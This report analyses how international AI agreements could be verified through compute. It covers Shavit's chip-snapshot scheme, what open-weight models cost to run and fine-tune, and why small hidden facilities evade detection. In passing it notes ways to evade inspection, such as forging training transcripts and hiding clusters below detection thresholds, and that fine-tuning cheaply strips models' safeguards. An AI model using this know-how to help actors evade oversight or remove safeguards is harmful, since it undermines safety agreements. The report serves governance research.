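# Verifying AI agreements when fine-tuning and inference need little compute

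## What training-run verification checks, and why small-scale AI escapes it

Verifying an AI agreement means checking that another party follows the agreed rules on how to build or use artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed several such agreements in response to the risk of catastrophe from the most capable AI systems, and the proposals rely mostly on controlling hardware. Training one of these systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that many chips are hard to hide. Running or modifying a system that someone else has trained and published takes far fewer chips, so an inspector who would detect the training may miss these activities.

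### Weights, training and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer sets the weights by running large amounts of text or other data through the network, measuring the errors, adjusting the weights slightly and repeating. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually to add a skill or change how it behaves. It typically takes much less computing than the original training, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and fine-tune it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download it.

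Researchers call computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A single H100 at full speed would have needed more than 600 years to do this. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement's rules apply. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and required developers to report any training run above it.

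### Why researchers chose compute as the thing to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The literature borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party whose computing is examined the prover and the party that examines it the verifier. Punishing violations is called enforcement and is separate from verification.

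No verification method gives certainty, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. An essay in War on the Rocks discusses the nuclear test ban talks, which failed to produce a complete ban. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that people can easily copy. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to focus on compute. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, because chips have known speeds. Its supply chain is also highly concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese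 company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The brief also gives a more basic reason to focus on compute, which is that frontier AI requires it.

The intrusion can also be limited to a small share of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. But they rate trained models as hard to detect. The popular comparison with uranium is weaker here because each bomb needs its own supply of enriched material, whereas one training run produces a model that can be copied any number of times.

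### Shavit's scheme

Much of the later work builds on a design from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. The design is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody has used large numbers of data-centre chips for a forbidden training run, without making developers reveal their data or models.

Verification starts on the chip. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split its weights across many. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the work and copies the weights then in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact weights could produce, and stores it where the owner cannot alter it. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap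 in innocuous weights just beforehand. Chips could report all this over a network through remote attestation, a signed statement of what software they have loaded. Shavit doubts that this would stop a state with unlimited physical access to its own chips from cheating, and so also proposes that inspectors check the chips for damage from tampering.

Inspectors need to examine only a sample. Suppose a run of *H* FLOP lasts *T* days on chips that each perform *a* FLOP per day. It occupies at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If the prover owns *C* chips, a chip picked at random took part with probability *H*/(*aTC*). If chips log *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that a given chip logged at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−*fT*). The product of the two is *q*, the chance that one inspection turns up evidence:

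*q* = (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

All of *s* inspections miss with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. To catch the run with probability *p*, when inspections come round once every *T* days, the verifier therefore needs

*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

Take PaLM, a Google model of 2022 that needed 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finishing it in 30 days would occupy nearly 1,000 H100s. In a stock of 100,000 chips that is about one in a hundred, and with one snapshot every ten days *q* comes to 0.94 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detection then takes about 245 inspections a month. Shavit's figures for other runs, on the same assumptions, show how quickly the work grows as the run shrinks:

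| Training run | Total FLOP | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Projected future model | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 |
| Projected future model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 |

For runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors could cover a world stock of ten million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency employed 280 inspectors in 2021. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation. For a job that fills only one chip for a month, the same arithmetic requires inspectors to examine about 95 of every 100 chips every month to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

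A hash is useful only if the verifier knows how the weights were produced. For each snapshot that inspectors find, the developer must therefore supply a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the run's settings and full copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the resulting weights are close to those the developer reported. The verifier can't require an exact match, because hardware noise makes even identical runs diverge. The checks run in a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so that secrets don't leak. There the verifier can also count the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material or test what the finished model can do.

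Checking the training transcript is the least finished part of the design. The technique comes from "proof of learning", a method for settling who owns a model, and researchers have since found ways to forge its transcripts. A state under inspection is harder to catch than a model thief, because it knows the true transcript and might spend more on a forgery than the training run cost. Shavit suggests partial defences, such as making developers commit to their data and settings before a run begins. The paper defines what a secure protocol would have to achieve but leaves finding one as an open problem.

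Finally, the verifier must know which chips exist. Shavit proposes that an international body count chips as they leave the factories and keep a directory of their owners from then on. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the required kind.

Even a perfect version of the scheme would miss some chips, as Shavit acknowledges. Hundreds of thousands of older chips lack the required security features. Others would need exemptions because they run climate models or other work that firmware cannot yet distinguish from AI training. The scheme also excludes consumer graphics cards, which are enough for small-scale training, some fine-tuning and running a model whose weights have been copied. Covering these cards with hardware controls would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds.

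Later frameworks kept most of this structure. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre documents what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones, and describe six largely independent ways to do it, from on-chip security to whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and three included rerunning declared work. Engineers have also started work on the components. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, but it does not address undeclared hardware.

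### Four activities and two kinds of violator

AI development includes several activities, and a rule that covers one may miss another. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, is the first stage and traditionally the largest. Shavit's scheme fits pre-training best. Scher and Thiergart also use the size of the pre-training run as a proxy for risk, but warn that agreements may eventually have to cover later stages.

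Large-scale reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training. The model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, so the chips alternate between inference and weight updates, which a verifier might hope to tell apart. One of Shavit's defences also fails here, because a developer cannot commit in advance to training data that the model has yet to generate.

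Fine-tuning, as the word is used here, differs from both more in how much compute it uses than in how it works. Inference takes up most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. A verifier could therefore detect a service with millions of users but miss a single copy run in secret.

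It also matters who is breaking the rules. The violator could be a state that signs the agreement and then hides what it does, or a private party, such as a company or a criminal group, inside a state that complies. Scher and Thiergart design for the state, which can build secret facilities and tamper with chips. The private party has fewer ways to hide its work, but it hardly needs them where the weights are public.

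Inspectors who uncovered a private violation would then have to decide whether the government was behind it. Baker and colleagues propose to settle this through reporting duties. They reason that a host government should be the first to notice violations on its own territory, so its silence suggests complicity. This inference is reasonable for a data centre but much weaker for a few machines that the host government was no more likely than anyone else to notice.

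### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on compute verification has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Compute verification reliably detects only AI activity that uses a large amount of compute.
2. Running a released model, or adapting it by fine-tuning, takes less compute than that.
3. Some of what people can do with this smaller amount is enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement.
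4. Therefore compute verification alone cannot secure the agreement.

"Large" in premise 1 has no fixed threshold. Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, a scope they chose partly to spare everyone else from inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the threshold falls, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips remain workable, but searching for hidden facilities becomes intractable. Premise 1 is therefore best supported for undeclared hardware, and it could be false inside declared data centres but true everywhere else.

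Premise 2 concerns weights that have already been published or stolen. Open-weight models spread irreversibly, and nobody can monitor their use centrally, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. Their built-in safeguards give limited protection, since researchers have undone even tamper-resistant ones by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Sastry and colleagues cite a team that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

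Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the agreement is for. An agreement meant to stop anyone from building a system more capable than today's might still work despite a lot of unmonitored use of existing models. But if the aim is to keep terrorists from getting help with designing a pathogen, the agreement could fail if they obtained even one copy of a model that provides it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the possibility that a model trained below a threshold could match models trained above it by using far more compute on each answer, though many techniques at the time stopped helping beyond some point. Such a model would escape a rule based on training FLOP, but an inspector who counts chips might still detect it, because inference on that scale may need a great many of them.

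The conclusion follows only if the harmful activity in premise 3 fits under the detection limit in premise 1. The word "alone" also matters, since Shavit accepts that small-scale misuse will need other laws. Shavit defends monitoring on the ground that the newest and most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in large runs. Baker and colleagues similarly think verification could give defenders time to understand a new capability before it spreads. An agreement with that aim could succeed even if all three premises were true of the older models already in circulation, provided the defences were ready in time.

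## The hardware and money needed to run and fine-tune open models

To run an open-weight model privately, a person or organisation mainly needs enough memory to hold it. Speed is a smaller problem, because chips that can hold the weights usually have more than enough computing power to serve a few users. A model that took thousands of chips to train can therefore run on eight or sixteen, and a small model can run on one gaming graphics card. Light fine-tuning adds little to the cost. Premise 2 holds comfortably in all these cases, but it is weaker when the further training is long reinforcement learning.

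### How much memory a model needs

A parameter is one of the numbers in a model's list of weights. The memory that the weights occupy is

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, at some loss of precision. At four bits, each parameter takes half a byte, plus a little for scaling factors shared by small groups of weights. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB for its weights at 16 bits and a little over 16 GB at four.

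The chips also need working memory. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips store intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that they don't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations running at once. An operator short of memory can keep the cache small by serving few users or allowing only short conversations.

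Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, picks 16 out of 896 experts. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). At two operations per active parameter, K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, roughly a 27th of what it would need if all its parameters were active. But it needs enough memory for all of them, because the next token may need a different 16 experts, and fetching them from a disk every time would be very slow.

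The weights can also be stored in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI chips but slower. In principle, a server with 2 TB of this memory could run K3 without any AI chip. A large server could plausibly read its memory at 500 GB per second. Each token would require reading at least 58 GB of active weights, so the model would produce at most eight or nine tokens a second, which is too slow for a business but perhaps fast enough for one user who is willing to wait.

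### From a gaming card to sixteen data-centre chips

The table compares models of four sizes, all stored at about four bits per parameter. The figures for Inkling, an open model from the US company Thinking Machines Lab, come from *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), published by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. K3's memory requirement comes from *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions for running K3 published by vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The H200 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with more memory (141 GB) and the same arithmetic speed, and the B300 is a newer chip with 288 GB.

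| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory needed | Nvidia chips that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model for a gaming card | 32 billion | up to 32 billion | 16 GB plus cache | 1 RTX 5090 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 180 GB | 1 B300 or 2 H200s |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 600 GB | 4 B300s or 8 H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,680 GB | 8 B300s or 16 H200s |

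The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG AI Research's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

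Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings up to October 2026, contains no newer estimate for gaming cards. If the lag has stayed the same, a gaming card could now run a model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, but this is only an extrapolation.

According to Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, the best open models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete. The lag is longer in some fields. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. For an agreement, the lag roughly indicates how long only a few companies have a new ability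 before anyone can download a model that has it.

Inkling, a trillion-parameter model, takes about 2 TB of memory at 16 bits and needs 16 H200 GPUs, but the four-bit version fits on one server with eight. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, as Axios reported in July 2026 in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*.

Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning open models, has published a much more compressed version of Inkling in a format called dynamic 1-bit. Hugging Face reports that this version is 86 per cent smaller than the original and keeps roughly 74 per cent of its accuracy by one measure. That makes it about 270 GB, or a little over two bits per parameter on average despite the format's name. Four workstation cards with 96 GB each could hold it. But it loses considerable accuracy, and a user with this hardware might do better with Inkling-Small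 at four bits.

Hugging Face also rents out a ready-made installation of Inkling-Small for $22 an hour. It runs on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards with 768 GB of memory in total and produces 140 tokens a second for a single user. Running it continuously costs about $530 a day, or $16,000 a month. Judging by memory alone, the four-bit version of the full Inkling would fit on the same cards.

Training a model of this size takes far more hardware than running it. Mistral, a French company, trained its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The weights have been public since late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). If the model compresses as well as Inkling does, anyone can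 run it on eight H200s, which are older chips, using one chip for every 500 that trained it.

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models on the market, and ahead of the others the company tested. K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per weight, but Moonshot prepared it for four-bit weights during fine-tuning, so the four-bit version is the official one and users lose nothing by choosing it. Its files total about 1.56 TB, which would fit on a 2 TB consumer drive and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

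Soon after the release, a user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 was running on 16 H200s in two servers. The weights took up about 103 GB on each chip. The cache had room for about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the million that K3 can handle in one conversation. The user's first attempt failed because a bug in vLLM's early support for K3 made the weights take up 130 GB per chip. A different program, SGLang, worked after two small fixes and took 13 minutes to start. The user therefore needed some engineering skill but not Moonshot's help or permission.

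The installation produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, about half the 32.9 that *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists for K3 as a hosted service. H200s can't calculate directly in K3's four-bit format, so they lose time converting the weights. Another user's summary on Moonshot AI's page cites vLLM tests in which Nvidia's newer GB300 reached 118 tokens a second per user, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once.

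Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, because K3 serves many users more cheaply when a large group of chips shares fast connections. K3 can reportedly run on 16, so a private user can ignore this advice and accept a higher cost per token. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and K3 needs fewer.

A better open model has already replaced K3. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, so it should need about the same hardware if Moonshot stores the weights in the same format. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4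 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Larger models may follow. The Chinese company DeepSeek was training one with two trillion parameters in September 2026 and planned to reach eight trillion, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), a news article relaying a report by The Information. At K3's ratio of bytes to parameters, eight trillion parameters would take up about 4.5 TB. Sixteen B300s could hold that with almost no memory left for the cache, so an operator would want three servers.

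The best open model may need more chips each year, even as the hardware needed for any given level of ability shrinks. *JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams, found that scores generally rise with the number of parameters. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored Mistral Large 4 and two other trillion-parameter models despite having about half as many parameters. A verifier worried about a particular capability would have to track the hardware needed for that capability.

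### One private copy and a service for millions

The user with 16 H200s also measured how output grew with the number of simultaneous requests. The last column converts the measured speeds into tokens per day.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, all requests | Tokens per second, each request | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 1.5 million |
| 8 | 43.9 | 5.5 | 3.8 million |
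| 16 | 76.9 | 4.8 | 6.6 million |
| 54 | 146.9 | 2.7 | 12.7 million |

Total output rises with the number of simultaneous requests because the chips can use each set of weights they read from memory for several requests before reading the next. Output was still growing at 54 requests, the most this configuration was set up to handle efficiently, so the hardware's maximum output is at least 12.7 million tokens a day.

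Even at that rate, the chips were almost idle when measured in FLOP, the unit that compute thresholds use. Generating 147 tokens a second takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 0.2 per cent of what 16 H200s can do at full speed. A year of this output would take about 10²¹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a model like K3. An inspector who added up FLOP would hardly notice such an installation, and would have more success counting chips or measuring memory.

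Running the model privately is expensive at this scale. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so buying 12.7 million from it would cost about $190. If an H200 rents for about $5.50 an hour, twice the price of one of Hugging Face's workstation cards, sixteen would cost about $2,100 a day, eleven times the price of buying the same output. An ordinary customer has little reason to pay that. Someone who has altered the weights, or who doesn't want Moonshot to see the requests, might think it worthwhile, and a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

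A service open to the public would need far more hardware. If a million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the total would be ten billion tokens a day, and at the measured rate the operator would need almost 800 such installations, or about 12,600 chips. A competent operator would get far more out of each chip, but even with a tenfold improvement the service would need more than 1,200 chips, and a million customers would know that it exists.

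A few million tokens a day may be enough for some purposes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. At K3's prices, $1,000 buys about 67 million output tokens, which the 16-chip installation would produce in a little over five days. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.3 is a different model and the work also involves reading a lot of input. Still, by this estimate a single private copy has enough capacity for at least one harmful use, as premise 3 requires.

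### How adapters and quantisation make fine-tuning cheap

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes much more memory than running the model. In a common set-up, each parameter needs about 16 bytes. Two hold the weight itself, two hold its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), and 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the adjustments. This comes to 512 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters and 15.6 TB for Inkling, which is more than 110 H200s can hold. The chips must also store intermediate results for the text the model is training on.

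A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The trainer freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Much of a neural network consists of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the trainer adds two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, and uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

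The product *BA* has the same shape as *W* but only *r*(*d* + *k*) adjustable numbers, compared with *dk* in *W*. With *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. Only these need gradients and running averages, so training takes little more memory than running the model. The arithmetic falls by only about a third, because every token must still pass through the whole frozen network and the errors must travel back through it.

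Quantised fine-tuning reduces memory use further by storing the frozen weights at four bits. The chip expands each block of weights to 16 bits when needed and then discards the expanded copy, while the adapter stays at higher precision. The model with 32 billion parameters then needs about 17 GB for its weights and 4 GB for the adapter and everything that goes with it. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so a job with short training examples fits on the same gaming card that runs the model. For Inkling, the same method cuts the requirement from more than 110 H200s to one server of eight.

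Adapters can store only a limited amount of new information, so they suit a change of behaviour or a narrow skill better than a large body of new knowledge. Teaching a model a whole scientific field might require updating all the weights. Adapters are also easy to share because the files are small. The one in the example would take up about half a gigabyte, so one person could train it and thousands of others could download it.

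### What a fine-tuning job costs

People who lack the hardware can pay a hosted service to fine-tune and run a model. Thinking Machines offers one called Tinker, where customers supply the training data and the company operates the chips. It opened to the public in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It has offered Inkling since that model's release. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists separate rates per million tokens for reading input, generating output and training. The operator of a hosted service can identify its customers, which gives regulators a possible point of control that home hardware lacks.

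Fine-tuning a model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, requires processing 30 million tokens. Huynh gives a July 2026 price of $0.44 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on the Tinker service. At that price, the job would cost $13.20. Huynh estimates that for small models Tinker charges two to four times the cost of the computing alone, so a person with suitable hardware would pay less.

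LLM Reference's *Tinker Models* lists Inkling at $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens. If training is priced at roughly the output rate, the same job would cost about $140. The true price could be several times higher, but any organisation could still easily afford it.

The arithmetic is just as small next to the original training. A standard approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

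because each active parameter takes about two operations when the network processes a token and four more when the errors travel back. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuning job comes to at most 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one part in 1.5 million. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed would do that much arithmetic in about five hours. In practice the job would occupy a server of eight for less than an hour, since one chip cannot hold the model. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors looking for a job that filled a single chip for a month already had to examine nearly every chip, so they would have almost no chance of finding this one.

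Removing a model's built-in safeguards is also a fine-tuning job, and often a smaller one. In 2023, one team spent $200 removing them from Llama 2 Chat, which is in line with these prices. Developers could raise the cost by making safeguards harder to train away, but at these rates most organisations could afford even a hundredfold increase.

### Where further training becomes expensive

The low prices apply when the training examples already exist. In reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own, and each attempt at a problem may take thousands of tokens of reasoning. Small runs are still affordable, and Hugging Face ran one on Inkling through Tinker as a demonstration. But costs rise quickly with the number of problems, the number of attempts at each and the length of those attempts.

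Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and lets the model make 16 attempts at each, with 20,000 tokens per attempt. One pass through the problems produces 3.2 billion tokens, and ten passes produce 32 billion. At Inkling's output price on Tinker, generating them would cost about $150,000, and training on them might cost as much again. This is about 2,000 times the bill for the small job above. The 16 H200s running K3 would take almost seven years to generate the tokens at the measured rate. Even with a tenfold gain in efficiency, generating them would take eight months, and training would take additional time.

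Leading developers go well beyond this. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on that model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so pre-training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version that reasons at length before it answers. Both numbers are approximate, but the difference suggests that the later training added something like 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40 per cent of the original run. That would occupy more than 1,100 H100s for a month if they ran at 40 per cent of top speed. The real number is probably higher, because chips work inefficiently while they generate attempts. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

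Premise 2 is therefore false for the most compute-intensive kind of adaptation. A group that wanted to use reinforcement learning to raise an open model's abilities well above their published level would need a facility of the size that verification schemes are designed to detect, unless it could spread the work over many small sites. But the developer only has to do the training once. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, anyone with enough memory to run K3 could get the results of the extra training by downloading the new model.

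## How small a hidden computing facility can be before inspectors miss it

Sixteen chips can run one of the strongest open models, so premise 1 depends on how small a collection of undeclared chips inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated this for facilities of several sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total speed). If nobody is trying to hide the facilities, they expect inspectors to find most of those with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chance of detection falls sharply below that size, and a facility with 100 has almost no distinctive features to look for.

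### Known chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. A verifier therefore has three tasks: preventing violations in monitored facilities, ensuring that all new chips go to them, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect only the search for undeclared chips to become intractable as the compute threshold falls.

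Inspectors can watch each known chip. A lower threshold gives them more chips to watch, which costs more, but each chip is no harder to watch. If doubts remain, they can have the whole facility switched off and check that it stays off. This argument covers only AI accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI. Older accelerators without built-in security would need measuring devices outside the chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether those would work in every case.

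New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because they pass through few companies. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors could track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and governments could halt production at any factory whose chips inspectors couldn't track. If the threshold fell far enough, simpler chips might be enough for a violation, and a secret factory could perhaps make those. But the factory would be larger and easier to find than the computing facility it supplied.

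Inspectors have no list of undeclared chips to start from. Smaller facilities give off weaker signs and resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include no measure for finding hidden capacity, and none of the eight examines whether its measures would still work for smaller facilities.

Their confidence about known chips covers only technical feasibility. They did not study legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone detects a violation.

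### Cooling equipment in satellite images

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. Satellite imaging is one such method, which makes it attractive for a first search.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW. Operators cool a site of this size with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The computing equipment fits in about 2,000 square metres, so the building has much more cooling than a typical building of its size.

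Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey of US commercial buildings in which 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, so well over 100,000 small buildings have a cooling tower. The size of the cooling equipment is a stronger clue than the presence of a tower, because a computing facility has to remove about 5 kW of heat for each square metre of floor, tens of times what an office needs.

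At 1,000 H100s, or 1 MW, designers switch to air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have on the roof or on a concrete pad. At 100 H100s, the facility fits in a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those of ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they still photograph only the exterior, and a country can refuse to let them fly over.

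The main evidence for a cut-off near 10 MW comes from a data-centre recognition program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With only four such sites, a program that could find half of all data centres below 10 MW would still miss all of them one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the cut-off could be anywhere in that range, or about 3,000 to 10,000 H100s.

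Koopmanschap and Barten list their reliance on this one analysis as a limitation. The analysis shows that a facility with 10,000 H100s can be detected, but it doesn't show that smaller ones can't be detected. A nationwide search would also produce false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a hundred, inspectors would have to rule out about 60,000 commercial buildings in the US.

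Some sites well above 10 MW may be hard to spot too. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how it locates large AI data centres, recommends looking in images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. But a standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

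### Electricity records

A data centre uses roughly the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night, so an analyst with a utility's records could search for large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on this scale, and the US government has identified 137 such mines. Investigators could still check a list of this length.

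The list grows quickly at lower power levels, as the table shows.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical outdoor cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on 3% of US commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
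| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning, as on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the US alone |

Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small factory is worth inspecting. But the records belong to utilities, and a government breaking the agreement could refuse to hand them over. The operator could also generate power on site, which would leave no utility records.

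### Tracing chips to their owners

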